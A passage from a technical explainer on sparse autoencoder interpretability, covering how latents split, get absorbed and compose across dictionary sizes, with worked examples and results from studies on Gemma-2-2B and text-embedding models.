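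So a feature labeled "novel" does not have to represent a new concept. In the fruit example with α = 2, stitching would label all three children novel because they fall just short of the threshold.

Many novel latents seem to represent something the small dictionary lacks, rather than refine the latents it already has. The 1,536-latent dictionary has a latent for the phrase "make sure", and the nearest latents in the 768-latent dictionary have a cosine of only about 0.3 with it. On tokens where this latent fires, the smaller dictionary's mean squared error is 3.29, against 2.52 for the larger one. On other tokens the gap is smaller, 2.70 against 2.23. Of the 1,536 latents, 657 (43%) are novel. Training noise is unlikely to account for most of them, because when Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of equal size, 94% of latents had a match with a cosine above 0.7. Adding all the novel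 latents to the smaller dictionary reduces its error by almost 10%, about half of the 18% difference between the two dictionaries.

Leask and colleagues swap in the reconstruction latents because these cannot simply be added. They link latents across the two dictionaries by the same threshold, then replace all the small-dictionary latents in each connected group with all the large-dictionary ones. A group may consist of one coarse latent and two narrower ones, which is ordinary splitting, but it may also contain several coarse latents. Some narrow latents closely resemble more than one coarse latent, and Leask and colleagues investigated this overlap further with meta-SAEs, which are trained on decoder directions.

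Adding the novel latents first and then swapping the groups expanded the dictionary in stages from 768 latents to 12,288. Swaps almost always reduced the number of active latents, but their effect on the error is less clear. In the staged sequence, swaps lowered the error on average, but a separate plot of their effects is described as showing a general increase. Both can be true if most swaps raise the error slightly and a few lower it a lot.

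### What a successful swap establishes

Let C₀(x) be the summed contribution of the latents that a swap removes, C₁(x) that of the latents it inserts, and e(x) the reconstruction error before the swap. With Δ(x) = C₀(x) − C₁(x), the error afterwards is e(x) + Δ(x), and the mean squared error changes by

2 E[e · Δ] + E‖Δ‖²

where E is the average over inputs. If the two groups made identical contributions, Δ would be zero and the error would not change at all. A swap that lowers the error is therefore evidence that the narrow latents do *not* reproduce the coarse latent's contribution. They replace it with something closer to the model's activation vector.

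A swap can even succeed because the sum claim is false. Suppose a split latent correctly fires at strength 1 on two apple tokens, while the coarse fruit latent fires at 1.155 on one and wrongly doesn't fire on the other. The swap corrects this miss and lowers the error. Yet no fixed weight on the split latent can reproduce the coarse latent, because the weight would have to be 1.155 on one token and zero on the other.

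Swapping in a latent from the large dictionary may also raise the error when the coarse activation is an exact weighted sum of the split activations. Suppose the small dictionary also has a latent for red things that already supplies part of what distinguishes apples from other fruit. Swapping in the apple latent would then supply that part twice, which may raise the error.

The same quantities could provide a better test. For a group with only one coarse latent, projecting Δ onto the coarse direction gives

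d₀ · Δ(x) = f₀(x) − Σᵢ (d₀ · dᵢ) fᵢ(x)

which is exactly the error in the projection claim. This error can never be larger than the length of Δ(x). If the average of ‖Δ‖² were small compared with the coarse latent's squared activation, the projection claim would be approximately true. The change in reconstruction error does not provide this bound, because the term 2 E[e · Δ] can cancel a large ‖Δ‖².

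### Do most coarse latents split?

Stitching suggests that many latents in a small dictionary have close counterparts in a larger one. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) go further, arguing that many should appear in *every* larger dictionary, and that a broad latent lost to splitting should eventually reappear as the dictionary grows.

Their theory assumes that a model's vector for an input is an exact sum of fixed "atomic" directions, with non-negative strengths and at most K atoms active at once. The directions must be far enough apart that the strengths can be recovered from the vector. Their main theorem, the recovery principle, also requires that no atom always accompanies another and that the strengths of active atoms vary over a continuous range. The learned dictionary must use K active latents, and its reconstruction error must be within a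 constant factor of the lowest possible.

Under these assumptions, a dictionary of m latents recovers atom i if

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

Here pᵢ is the probability that the atom is active, C is a constant, and T(m) is the sum of the probabilities of all atoms beyond the m most common. An atom is recovered if some latent has nearly the same direction and fires on nearly the same inputs. As the dictionary grows, T(m) shrinks, so the guarantee extends to rarer atoms and still covers the common ones. The guarantee is weak. If the probability of the i-th most common atom is proportional to 1/i², the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered grows only as √m, so quadrupling the dictionary size doubles that number. In simulations with known atoms, the dictionaries recovered a much larger fraction than the guarantee implies.

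This seems to contradict Dorrell's argument that splitting can continue until every ray of data has its own latent, but the assumptions differ. Dorrell considers an L1 penalty, which rewards using fewer active latents, whereas Peng and colleagues allow up to K active latents and don't reward using fewer. They also consider only dictionaries whose directions are well separated, which excludes a dictionary with a latent for each of many nearly identical rays. The usual SAE loss doesn't enforce that separation.

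Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two text-embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, so these results may not apply to a language model's activations on individual tokens. The researchers leave that question as a next step. They trained TopK dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million vectors. For each pair of sizes, they matched latents one to one with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7, and called a latent persistent if it had a match in every larger dictionary.

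About 70% of the latents in the 4,096-latent dictionaries were persistent. The table also gives the share of latents that had a match in a second Gemini dictionary of the same size, trained from a different random seed.

| Dictionary size | Match in another seed, Gemini | Persistent, Gemini | Persistent, Nemotron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% | 50.6% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% | 69.4% |
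| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% | 38.9% |

At 32,768 latents, changing the dictionary size loses only slightly more of the Gemini latents than changing the random seed. Some of the latents without a match in larger dictionaries may therefore be specific to one training run rather than coarse latents that have split.

Yet a match at 0.7 does not rule out splitting. With α = 1, one-to-one matching would pair the coarse fruit latent with one of its children and count it as persistent even though it had split. Peng and colleagues also used a stricter rule that rejects any pair with a competing match. For dictionaries trained on different data, this rule lowered the share of matches only slightly, from 26–59% to 25–57%, but those dictionaries were all the same size, so splitting was less likely to affect the matches.

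Comparing activations guards better against this mistake. A child of a sparse parent would need about half of the parent's squared activation to reach a correlation of 0.7, so none of three equal children would count as a match. When Peng and colleagues required an activation correlation of at least 0.7, 59.7% of the Gemini latents and 66.4% of the Nemotron latents at size 4,096 were still persistent. These figures are lower bounds, because the search considered only a limited number of candidates for each latent. So in these two models, most latents at that size have a single close counterpart in every larger dictionary, and no sum is needed to recover them.

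### Broad latents that disappear and return

The recovery principle does not cover a parent atom that is active whenever its child is, because the child then never appears alone. Peng and colleagues prove a separate theorem for families of one parent and two children in which exactly one child is active whenever the parent is. A large enough dictionary should have a latent that fires on nearly the same inputs as the parent, and one for each child.

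They tested this on word prefixes, the locations of cities and the classification of species. For each category, such as words beginning with "a", they chose the latent and threshold that best identified its members in one half of the data and scored them on the other half. The score was F1, which combines the share of members found with the share of detections that are correct. At every level of the three hierarchies, the average score was highest for dictionaries with 65,536 or 131,072 latents. Broad and narrow latents also appeared together. In the largest Gemini dictionary, a latent for food has one for potatoes beneath it, which in turn has one for hash browns.

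For some categories, the broad latent's coverage falls as the dictionary grows, then recovers. The dictionary with 512 latents has one that fires on nearly all words beginning with "a". No latent does so at intermediate sizes, but one does at 131,072.

Dictionary size alone may not explain why the broad latent returns. Peng and colleagues allowed 32 active latents in dictionaries of up to 4,096 latents, 64 in those of up to 32,768, and 128 in the two largest. When they allowed 128 at the smaller sizes too, the dip disappeared. They conclude that splitting may result mainly from allowing too few active latents. If so, a broad latent could return because the higher limit lets it be active alongside a narrow one.

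Even when a parent latent returns, its strength is not fully determined. If the parent atom has direction a and strength z, and its child has direction c and strength y, then for any λ ≥ 0

za + yc = (z + λy)a + y(c − λa)

Both sides give the same vector using two active latents, and the parent fires on the same inputs in both. But with z = y = 1 and λ = 0.5, the parent's activation is 1 on the left and 1.5 on the right. This difference does not affect an F1 score, which depends only on whether a latent passes its threshold.

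### Coarse directions as "molecules"

Peng and colleagues explain the disappearance with a "molecular model", in which a latent's direction can be a molecule, or weighted sum, of several atoms. In an example with orthogonal atoms for pet, cat and dog, every input contains pet and either cat or dog, each at strength 1. With one latent for the family, the best direction is (2 pet + cat + dog)/√6, which fires at 1.22 on both cat and dog inputs. With two latents, the best directions are pet-plus-cat and pet-plus-dog, so neither latent fires on the whole family. With three latents and two allowed to be active at once, the dictionary can represent each atom separately.

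Going from one latent to two is the same as the fruit example with two children, so all three claims hold. With three latents, the projection still gives the correct 1.22, but only if the sum includes the pet latent. The cat or dog latent alone contributes 0.41, a third of the correct value. Once a general latent reappears, it is no longer correct to project only the specific latents.

Peng and colleagues looked for molecules in trained dictionaries by treating the directions of the 131,072-latent Gemini dictionary as stand-ins for atoms. One latent in the 4,096-latent dictionary fires on texts about transformations, the Transformers films and electrical transformers. A weighted sum of 17 directions from the large dictionary reproduces its direction with a cosine of 0.975. They chose the 17 one at a time from all 131,072, each time taking the direction that best fitted the remainder. The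 same procedure with random directions would reach a cosine of only about 0.3, so the fit is good evidence for the direction claim, although the weights can be negative. The coarse latent's activations do not follow the same sum. One of the 17 directions belongs to a latent for change in general, which fires on many texts that do not activate the coarse latent.

For words beginning with "a", the researchers used ordinary least squares to fit each smaller dictionary's directions as weighted sums of the large dictionary's latents for "a" and its two-letter prefixes. The table lists the main positive terms and the share of words with each prefix on which the latent reaches its threshold.

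| Dictionary size | Direction in terms of the 131,072 dictionary | "ab" words | "ap" words | "as" words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.91 a + 0.11 as + 0.08 ab + 0.03 ap + 0.02 ah | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 0.92 a + 0.10 ah | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 2,048 | 0.85 ab + 0.36 a | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| 2,048 | 0.84 ap + 0.34 a | 0% | 89% | 0% |
| 2,048 | 0.79 as + 0.36 a | 0% | 0% | 78% |
| 131,072 | a | 95% | 93% | 98% |

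The general latent at 2,048 has almost the same component along "a" as the latent at 512, but it misses most of the words that the specific latents detect. The specific latents' directions also have a substantial component along "a", as the molecular model predicts.

Among these comparisons, the least-squares fit comes closest to the regression that would test the sum claim, but it fits decoder directions, not activations. Neither Leask and colleagues nor Peng and colleagues regressed a coarse latent's activation on the activations of its split latents.

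The coefficients allow a rough prediction of what such a regression should find. The prediction treats the large dictionary's directions as orthogonal, which is reasonable for a typical pair of these latents (their median cosine is 0.008), and ignores the terms that the table omits. Under these assumptions, the coarse direction at 512 has a cosine of about 0.84 with the general latent at 2,048 and 0.40 with the "ab" latent. If the projection claim is true, a regression on activations should return roughly these weights. The best weighted sum of *directions* has quite different weights, about 0.88 and 0.09. The "ab" latent is almost unnecessary for reconstructing the coarse direction, because the general latent already supplies most of it, but it matters much more for the coarse activation, because the general latent does not reach its threshold on about three quarters of the "ab" words.

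## When a specific feature silences the general one

The general "a" latent that misses most "ab" words is an example of absorption, which *A is for Absorption* named and attributed to the pressure for sparsity. In absorption, the general latent fails to fire on some inputs where a more specific latent fires, and the specific latent's decoder includes the general direction.

### Why sparsity rewards the silence

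Let e₁ and e₂ be orthogonal unit vectors, where e₁ is the direction for "starts with S" and e₂ is the direction for everything else the model represents about the word "short". An ordinary S-word such as "sun" has the activation vector e₁, "short" has e₁ + e₂, and words that don't start with S have the zero vector. Since "short" starts with S, e₂ never appears without e₁.

A person would probably design a dictionary with latent A for e₁ and latent B for e₂. On "short" both fire at strength 1, so the L1 penalty is 2λ. *A is for Absorption* shows how training can lower this penalty gradually without losing any accuracy. For a number δ between 0 and 1, let the encoder and decoder vectors be

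w_A = e₁ − δe₂ and w_B = e₂

d_A = e₁ and d_B = e₂ + δe₁

With δ = 0 this is the dictionary a person would design. As δ grows, A's encoder subtracts more and more of the "short" direction. On "sun" nothing changes, because e₂ is absent and A still fires at 1. On "short", A fires at (e₁ − δe₂) · (e₁ + e₂) = 1 − δ and B fires at 1. The reconstruction is

(1 − δ)e₁ + (e₂ + δe₁) = e₁ + e₂

which is exact for every δ, because B's decoder supplies whatever A no longer does. If "short" has probability p and the other S-words have probability q, the average total activation is p(2 − δ) + q. Every increase in δ lowers it, so gradient descent can move all the way to δ = 1, where A is silent on "short".

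Shi and colleagues point out that this proof leaves the decoder vectors unnormalized and compares only one family of solutions, so it does not establish that the best possible dictionary absorbs. The lack of normalization does not matter. If d_B must have length 1, B has to fire at √(1 + δ²) to write the same vector, and the total activation on "short" becomes 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²). This total keeps falling as δ rises, from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.62 at δ = 0.5 and 1.41 at δ = 1.

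Dorrell's condition on pairs of latents, which the "labrador" and "dog" example illustrated, helps with the other, more important limitation. It rules out every δ below 1, because for those values B fires only when A does and their directions differ. Checking δ = 1 requires computing (f_B(x) − m_B)/m_B, where m_B is B's average activation, on all the inputs where A doesn't fire. At any local optimum of the L1 loss, the negative of the cosine between the two decoder directions must lie within the range of these values.

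At δ = 1, A does not fire on irrelevant words, where the value is −1, or on "short", where it is large and positive. The negative cosine, −0.71, lies between these two values. The condition also holds with A and B exchanged, so the absorbing dictionary passes. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proves a compatible result by a different argument, showing that hierarchies of concepts induce absorption patterns that are partial minima of the training loss. At a partial minimum, changing only the encoder or only the decoder does not reduce the loss, so training can settle there even if a better dictionary exists.

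Trained toy autoencoders behave as the argument predicts. *A is for Absorption* describes an SAE with four latents trained on data built from four orthogonal features in 50 dimensions. The first feature was present on 25% of inputs and each of the others on 5%. When all four occurred independently, the SAE recovered every one. When the second feature could occur only together with the first, the first latent stopped firing on inputs containing both, and the second latent's decoder became a mixture of both directions. The SAE still recovered the two unrelated features perfectly. It had a latent for every feature, so a shortage of latents can't explain the result. This distinguishes absorption from hedging, in which a latent mixes in a feature that has no latent of its own.

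Absorption also appeared without an L1 penalty, in a BatchTopK SAE that the researchers trained on twelve features. This kind of SAE fixes the average number of active latents across a batch of inputs, which the researchers set to two.

### What the two latents recover

If δ = 1 and decoder directions have length 1, latent A has decoder direction e₁ and fires only when the specific concept is absent. Latent B has decoder direction (e₁ + e₂)/√2 and fires with activation √2 when both concepts are present. The general concept's strength is e₁ · x, which is 1 on every S-word.

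| Input | General concept | A alone | A + B, unweighted | Projection of both onto e₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sun" (e₁) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "short" (e₁ + e₂) | 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 1 |

The general latent alone misses "short". Adding the two activations without weights gives "short" too high a value, because B's activation also includes e₂. The projection multiplies B's activation by its cosine with e₁, so √2 becomes √2 × 0.71 = 1. The projection claim and the sum claim with weights of 1 and 0.71 are therefore both true of the general concept.

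The direction claim is also true, since A's decoder direction is e₁ itself, but it is misleading. Comparing decoder directions would show a perfect match for the general concept without revealing that the matching latent doesn't activate on some of the concept's inputs.

The claims also hold for the coarse latent of a smaller dictionary. In the toy experiment, the specific concept accompanies a fifth of the general concept's occurrences. At these frequencies, a dictionary with a single latent learns the direction d₀ = 0.973e₁ + 0.230e₂. The projection onto d₀ is 0.973 for "sun" and 1.203 for "short". Projecting the larger dictionary's two latents onto d₀ gives exactly the same values, and d₀ is a weighted sum of their directions, with weights of 0.74 for A and 0.33 for B.

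In this example, absorption refutes none of the three claims, but it makes the unweighted sum wrong, and the recovery requires every absorbing latent. Without B, the prediction for "short" is 0 instead of 1.203, and no weight on A can correct it.

### Varying strengths and imperfect hierarchies

The example is unusually simple because both concepts always have strength 1. An absorbing latent adds the general and specific directions in a fixed ratio, so it cannot represent a word on which the general concept is a little weaker than usual. *A is for Absorption* describes another toy experiment in which the general feature's strength varied slightly around 1. The general latent then fired weakly on many of the inputs it would otherwise have missed, adding back a small amount of the general direction. This is called partial absorption.

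They also let the specific feature occur without the general one 5% of the time, which weakened the absorption but did not remove it. The table gives activations from both experiments. The last column is calculated from those activations, assuming decoder directions of length 1 and accurate reconstruction when both features are present at full strength.

| Experiment | General strength | Specific strength | General latent | Specific latent | Projection of both onto e₁ |
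|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varying strength | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 | 1.00 |
| Varying strength | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 | 0.90 |
| Varying strength | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 | 0.78 |
| Imperfect hierarchy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.05 | 0.99 |
| Imperfect hierarchy | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.29 |

When the strength varies, the projection stays accurate until the general latent switches off. The specific latent then contributes 0.78 of the general direction when the true value is 0.75. The general latent cannot offset the excess because its activation is never negative.

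The last row shows a more serious failure, in which the projection gives 0.29 even though the general concept is absent. This happens because the specific latent adds some of the general direction whenever it fires. In a similar run with a sparsity penalty four times as strong, the general latent did not fire when both features were present, and the specific latent fired at 1.40 with the general feature and at 0.70 without it. Projecting the specific latent's contribution onto e₁ then gives about 0.5 when the general concept is absent. Projection therefore undoes absorption reliably only if the specific concept implies the general one.

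These experiments also suggested a remedy, which is to make the encoder and decoder share their weights. Absorption requires latent A to detect e₁ − e₂ but write e₁. With shared weights, a latent that subtracts e₂ when it reads must also subtract it when it writes, which spoils the reconstruction of "sun". In toy runs, SAEs with tied weights recovered the true features, both when the features were orthogonal and when ten features were represented in nine dimensions, though reconstruction was imperfect in the second case.

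Tying the encoder and decoder weights may not prevent absorption when the specific concept is common. Suppose e₁ is the general concept's direction and e₂ the specific one's, and two tied latents lie along (e₁ − e₂)/√2 and (e₁ + e₂)/√2. On "short", only the second fires, at 1.41. On "sun", both fire at 0.71, and their contributions add up to e₁. Reconstruction is perfect in both cases, and the total activation is 1.41 on every S-word. Latents along e₁ and e₂ would have a total activation of 1 on "sun" and 2 on "short". The rotated pair therefore has the lower average penalty if the specific concept is present on more than 41% of the general concept's inputs. In the toy runs with orthogonal features, it was present on 20%. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of several sizes together, reduce measured absorption without tying the weights.

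### First letters in a language model

Looking for absorption in real SAEs requires a concept whose presence is known for every input. *A is for Absorption* uses the first letter of a word. Its prompts give a language model a few words with their first letters, then a new word whose first letter the model has to supply. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, does this well. The paper uses only words that are single tokens made of English letters, with an optional leading space.

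For each of the 26 letters, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activation vector's entries. They used the activation vector at the position of the new word, training on 80% of the words and testing on the other 20%. The probe's weight vector estimates the direction in which the model represents the letter, and its classifications serve as a reference for the SAE latents. For each letter, they then picked the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's. Usually one latent, or at most a few, stood out clearly.

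Most of the SAEs came from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection for the Gemma 2 models. The researchers tested all of its SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents for the residual stream (the running total to which each layer adds its output) of Gemma-2-2B. They also trained SAEs on the first eight layers of two other small models, with L1 SAEs for Qwen2 0.5B and both L1 and TopK SAEs for Llama 3.2 1B. No Gemma Scope SAE had latents that matched the probes' F1 scores. SAEs with few active latents tended to have letter latents that were usually right when they fired but missed many words, while those with many active latents tended to have letter latents that missed fewer words but fired wrongly more often.

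One SAE for layer 3, with about 16,000 latents and an average of 59 active, has a latent for "starts with S" that scores an F1 of 0.81. It fires on most S-words but not on "short", although the probe classifies "short" correctly and the model can spell it. A latent for variants of the word, such as "short" and "SHORT", fires instead.

The "short" latent's decoder direction has a cosine of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the general latent's. But the "short" latent fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. An unweighted sum of activations would be about five times as large for "short" as for an ordinary S-word, while the projection onto the probe direction is roughly the same for both.

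To test whether the model uses the decoder's overlap with the probe, the researchers ran two interventions. First, they set each active latent to zero in turn and measured the change in the difference between the model's score for the correct letter and its average score for the other letters. They added the SAE's reconstruction error back in so that only the removed latent could affect the output. Removing the "short" latent lowered the difference by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect above 0.5. Second, they removed the probe direction from the "short" latent's contribution and found that zeroing the remainder had no significant effect. The model therefore relied on the latent's small component along the probe direction to identify S as the first letter of "short".

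In a third intervention, the researchers zeroed the main latent for a word's true first letter and set the latent for another letter to its usual strength. In the best SAEs this often changed the model's answer, but the averages hid large differences between words, from a complete switch to no change at all. Absorption could explain the unaffected words, since zeroing a latent that is already inactive removes nothing.

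### Counting the absorbed words

The absorption metric automates this reasoning across many words. It must first exclude harmless splitting, such as when one SAE has separate latents for lowercase "l" and uppercase "L" that together cover words beginning with L. To find such groups, the researchers fitted a classifier to the best single latent for a letter, then to the best two, and so on, adding latents as long as each one raised the F1 score by more than 0.03.

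The metric then uses the words on which all the letter's latents are inactive but the probe is correct. For each word, it estimates the effect of removing each active latent, using integrated gradients, a faster approximation to removing them one by one. It counts a word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity with the probe above 0.025 and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words that the probe classifies correctly. When a letter has more than 200 missed words, the metric estimates the count from a random sample of 200.

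Absorption appeared in every SAE tested, including the L1 and TopK SAEs for the other two models. Shi and colleagues report that the average rate for Gemma-2-2B reached about 0.35 in the worst cases. The rate rose with the dictionary's size and sparsity. Both trends fit the mechanism, because a larger dictionary has more latents for individual words and a sparser one gains more from silencing a general latent.

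The exact rates are less certain than the trends. The metric misses cases in which several latents absorb a letter together or the general latent still fires weakly, so it probably underestimates absorption. The researchers say that other reasonable thresholds give similar results, but Shi and colleagues note that nobody has estimated how often the metric detects absorption where there is none. The measurements cover only one task and layers 0 to 17. By layer 18, the model has copied the letter to the position where it gives its answer, so removing a latent at the original word no longer affects the output.

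*A is for Absorption* also proposes a version of the metric that works at every layer. It replaces the removal of latents with a projection onto the probe direction p. A latent i counts as absorbing if it supplies more than a chosen share τ of the total:

fᵢ(x)(dᵢ · p) / (x · p) > τ

The numerator is one term of the projection claim, with the probe direction in place of d₀. Summing the shares of several latents would also detect joint absorption. The researchers preferred the stricter metric because they wanted to show that the absorbing latents affect what the model does.

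### Why absorbing latents are hard to find

An absorbing latent's label rarely mentions the general concept, because researchers usually label a latent from the texts on which it fires most strongly. For the "short" latent, these texts contain the word "short", and nothing about them suggests that the latent has a role in spelling. A search of the labels for "starts with S" would return the general latent and none of the absorbing ones.

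Searching by direction doesn't work well either. Absorbing latents typically have a cosine of 0.05 to 0.15 with the probe, far below the 0.4 and 0.7 thresholds researchers use to match latents between dictionaries. Lowering the threshold brings in unrelated latents. Activation vectors in Gemma-2-2B have 2,304 dimensions, so the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.02. Among 16,384 random directions, about 130 would have a cosine above 0.05 with the probe, and nearly 1,900 would exceed the metric's threshold of 0.025. This is why the metric also requires a large effect on the model's answer.

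Comparing activations within a dictionary fails for a different reason. Under full absorption, the general and absorbing latents never fire together, so their activation similarity is zero. A smaller dictionary may still have a coarse latent that fires on "short", and the "short" latent would then have a high masked similarity with it. But any other latent that always fires on "short" would also have a high masked similarity, even if it contributes nothing to the letter.

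A more reliable way to search is to start with inputs on which the general latent should fire but does not, and check which other latents supply the missing direction. This requires labels or a probe for the concept. First letters are easy to label, but for a concept such as deception, researchers may have no independent way to know which inputs the latent missed.

Even with labels, the list of absorbing latents can be long. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* re-examines the first-letter task with 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and about 169,000 tokens. Most absorbing latents respond to a word or stem, often with its translations, such as "home", "hogar" and "hjem". Each absorbing latent accounts for about 1% of the general latent's misses, and together they account for 50–71%. Recovering one letter would therefore take dozens of latents and still leave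 many of the misses.

The same work questions whether a child latent is really absorbing its parent in these cases. It compares the inputs that activate each absorbing latent with those that activate the general one, and reports that for 99.99% of absorbing latents, neither set of inputs contains the other. This is almost automatic, because an absorbing latent must fire on some inputs that the general latent misses. A more informative finding is that about half of the tokens on which absorbing latents fire don't begin with the letter. For example, one SAE has a latent that responds roughly to an "s" near the start of a token. It misses 682 tokens that begin with "s", and 306 of these activate a latent for the fragment "st", which also fires on "estanding".

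If an absorbing latent also adds the letter's direction on tokens without that letter, projecting its contribution will falsely indicate the letter, as in the toy experiment with an imperfect hierarchy. Other latents may cancel this error in the full reconstruction, but a sum over only the general and absorbing latents would exclude those other latents.

In TopK SAEs, the general latent can also fail to fire even if its encoder hasn't learned to subtract anything. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* finds that on most of the missed tokens, the general latent's value before the TopK step is still positive, but enough other latents have larger values to exclude it. Reading that earlier value might detect the general concept on these tokens without a list of absorbing latents. This would not work at δ = 1 in the example above, where the encoder itself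 gives zero.

### When the general latent replaces the specific ones

In *HiPACE*, published in September 2026, Zhang and colleagues use "absorption" for nearly the reverse of this process: a shared parent direction replaces the latents for its children. The replacement pays above the threshold from the fruit example, where the cost of the k − 1 latents saved outweighs the error of α²k from the missing offsets:

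λ ≥ α²k/(k − 1)

With one active child, no value of λ is high enough, since the parent latent incurs the same penalty as the child latent and leaves an error. As the number of active children grows, the threshold falls towards α². Zhang and colleagues also consider using the parent latent with separate latents for some of the offsets. This combination has a lower loss than the parent alone only if λ is below α², and a lower loss than the children alone only if λ is above a value greater than α², so it can never beat both.

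The two kinds of absorption can occur in the same dictionary. Suppose it has latents for fruit, apple, banana and pear, with α = 1 and λ = 2. On a text that mentions only apples, using the apple latent adds 2 to the loss, while using the fruit latent adds 2 and leaves an error of 1. The apple latent therefore fires and the fruit latent is silent, which is absorption in the sense used so far. On a text that mentions all three fruits, using the three specific latents adds 6, while using the fruit latent adds 2 and leaves an error of 3, for a total of 5. The fruit latent therefore fires, at strength 3, and the specific latents are silent. Projecting the contributions of all four latents onto v gives the correct values, 1 for the first text and 3 for the second. Neither the fruit latent alone nor the specific latents alone would give both.

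The evidence for the threshold mostly concerns which directions a dictionary contains. In simulations that compared the two losses directly, the crossover came within 15% of the prediction in all 30 settings. For SAEs trained on Pythia-160m, Zhang and colleagues measured how much better the decoder directions matched a family's parent direction than its children's. The theory predicts a smaller difference for families with a higher threshold. After controlling for family size, they found that the rank correlation between the threshold and this difference was −0.68 at layer 6 and −0.93 at layer 11. In families they had not used to develop the measure, it was −0.61 and −0.91. These results support the predicted ordering of families, but they don't measure how often a general latent fails to fire, so they can't be compared with the first-letter absorption rates.

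## When finer features combine independent concepts

Most of the split latents discussed so far represent kinds of the coarse concept, as apples are a kind of fruit. A larger dictionary may also have latents for combinations of unrelated concepts, such as "blue square" in place of "blue" and "square". This is called composition, and it differs from absorption because neither concept implies the other.

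### Six simple latents or nine compounds

Leask and colleagues illustrate composition with a network that represents three colours (red, green and blue) and three shapes (circle, triangle and square). A small dictionary might have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape. A larger one might have nine, one for each combination.

Suppose three colour directions cᵢ and three shape directions sⱼ are orthogonal unit vectors. Each input combines one colour and one shape, x = cᵢ + sⱼ, and all nine combinations are equally common. The small dictionary activates one colour latent and one shape latent, each at strength 1, so the L1 penalty is 2λ. In the large dictionary, each compound latent has the direction (cᵢ + sⱼ)/√2. Only one fires, at strength √2, so the reconstruction is still perfect and the penalty is 1.41λ. A limit on the number of active latents also favours the compounds.

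The drawback of compound latents is that a dictionary needs 10,000 of them to cover 100 words in 100 contexts, compared with 200 simple latents. Only a large dictionary has room for that many. The latent for word-initial P fits this pattern, since it splits by context in larger dictionaries. Bricken and colleagues report that latents for a context, regardless of token, also split into latents for a single token in that context, such as "<" in HTML.

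### Recovering "blue" from the compounds

The small dictionary's "blue" latent has direction c_blue and fires at 1 on blue inputs. On each of those inputs, exactly one of the three blue compounds fires, at √2. So for every input

f_blue = (f_blue circle + f_blue triangle + f_blue square) / √2

The sum claim is true here, because "blue" equals a weighted sum of the blue compounds, each with a weight of 0.707. The projection claim is also true, because each weight equals the cosine between "blue" and that compound, and the other six compounds are at right angles to "blue".

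The direction claim is false because no weighted sum of the nine vectors cᵢ + sⱼ gives "blue" and nothing else. Suppose the weights are in a grid with a row for each colour and a column for each shape. The sum's component along each colour is that row's total, and its component along each shape is that column's total. To get only "blue", the blue row must total 1, and the other rows and all the columns must total 0. The nine weights would then add up to 1 by rows and 0 by columns, which is impossible.

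To find how close a weighted sum can come, consider the unit vector

n = (c₁ + c₂ + c₃ − s₁ − s₂ − s₃) / √6

Every compound is at right angles to n, because the components of its colour and shape parts along n cancel. Sums of compounds are therefore also at right angles to n, but "blue" has a component of 1/√6 along it. Sums of compounds can reproduce only the remaining 5/6 of the squared length of "blue", so their highest possible cosine similarity with "blue" is √(5/6), or about 0.913.

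Reaching a cosine of 0.913 requires weights of 5/18 on each blue compound and −1/18 on each of the six red and green compounds, so part of the fit comes from subtraction. With non-negative weights, only the blue compounds help, and the best cosine is 0.866. The parent of three fruits with α = 1 gives the same value because the blue compounds have the same structure, with blue as the parent and the shapes as offsets.

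In the fruit example, the direction claim was true of the latent that the small dictionary learned, but here it is false even for the learned latent. The fruit latent had to include some of each fruit's offset because no other latent could represent it. The "blue" latent includes no shape because the shapes have their own latents.

The sum and projection claims also require the strengths of the colour and shape to have a fixed ratio. If blue has strength 2 and square has strength 1, the "blue square" latent fires at 3/√2, or about 2.12, and it fires at the same value if the strengths are reversed. The projection onto "blue" is therefore 1.5 in both cases. The correct values are 2 and 1, and no fixed weight can give both. A larger dictionary could fix this by having separate "blue square" latents for different ratios.

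Inputs with a colour but no shape, such as a blue sky, cause another error. The vector c_blue lies outside the span of the compounds, and the most accurate reconstruction from non-negative activations includes c_blue with a coefficient of only 0.75.

### One fine latent, several coarse parents

For the fruit latents, we could write the coarse direction as a sum of the fine ones. With composition, the exact equation runs the other way:

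d_blue square = (d_blue + d_square) / √2

The fine direction for "blue square" is a sum of the coarse directions for "blue" and "square", so "blue square" has two parents. This is one explanation for why graphs linking latents across dictionary sizes are not trees.

The activations do not follow the same equation. No weighted sum of the six simple activations equals the activation of "blue square", since any weights that give the right value on blue squares, and zero on blue circles and red squares, give a negative value on red circles. The compound needs a conjunction:

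f_blue square = √2 · ReLU(f_blue + f_square − 1)

So one adds coarse directions to get a fine direction, but adds fine activations to get a coarse activation.

This complicates stitching, which swaps groups of latents between dictionaries. Each compound has a cosine of 0.707 with both of its parts, just above the 0.7 threshold, so all fifteen latents form a single connected group. "Blue" cannot be swapped for the three blue compounds alone, because the compounds would add shapes that the shape latents already supply. If colours were twice as strong as shapes, each compound would have a cosine of 0.89 with its colour and 0.45 with its shape. The threshold would then link each compound only to its colour, so composition would look like ordinary splitting.

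### Taking decoder directions apart

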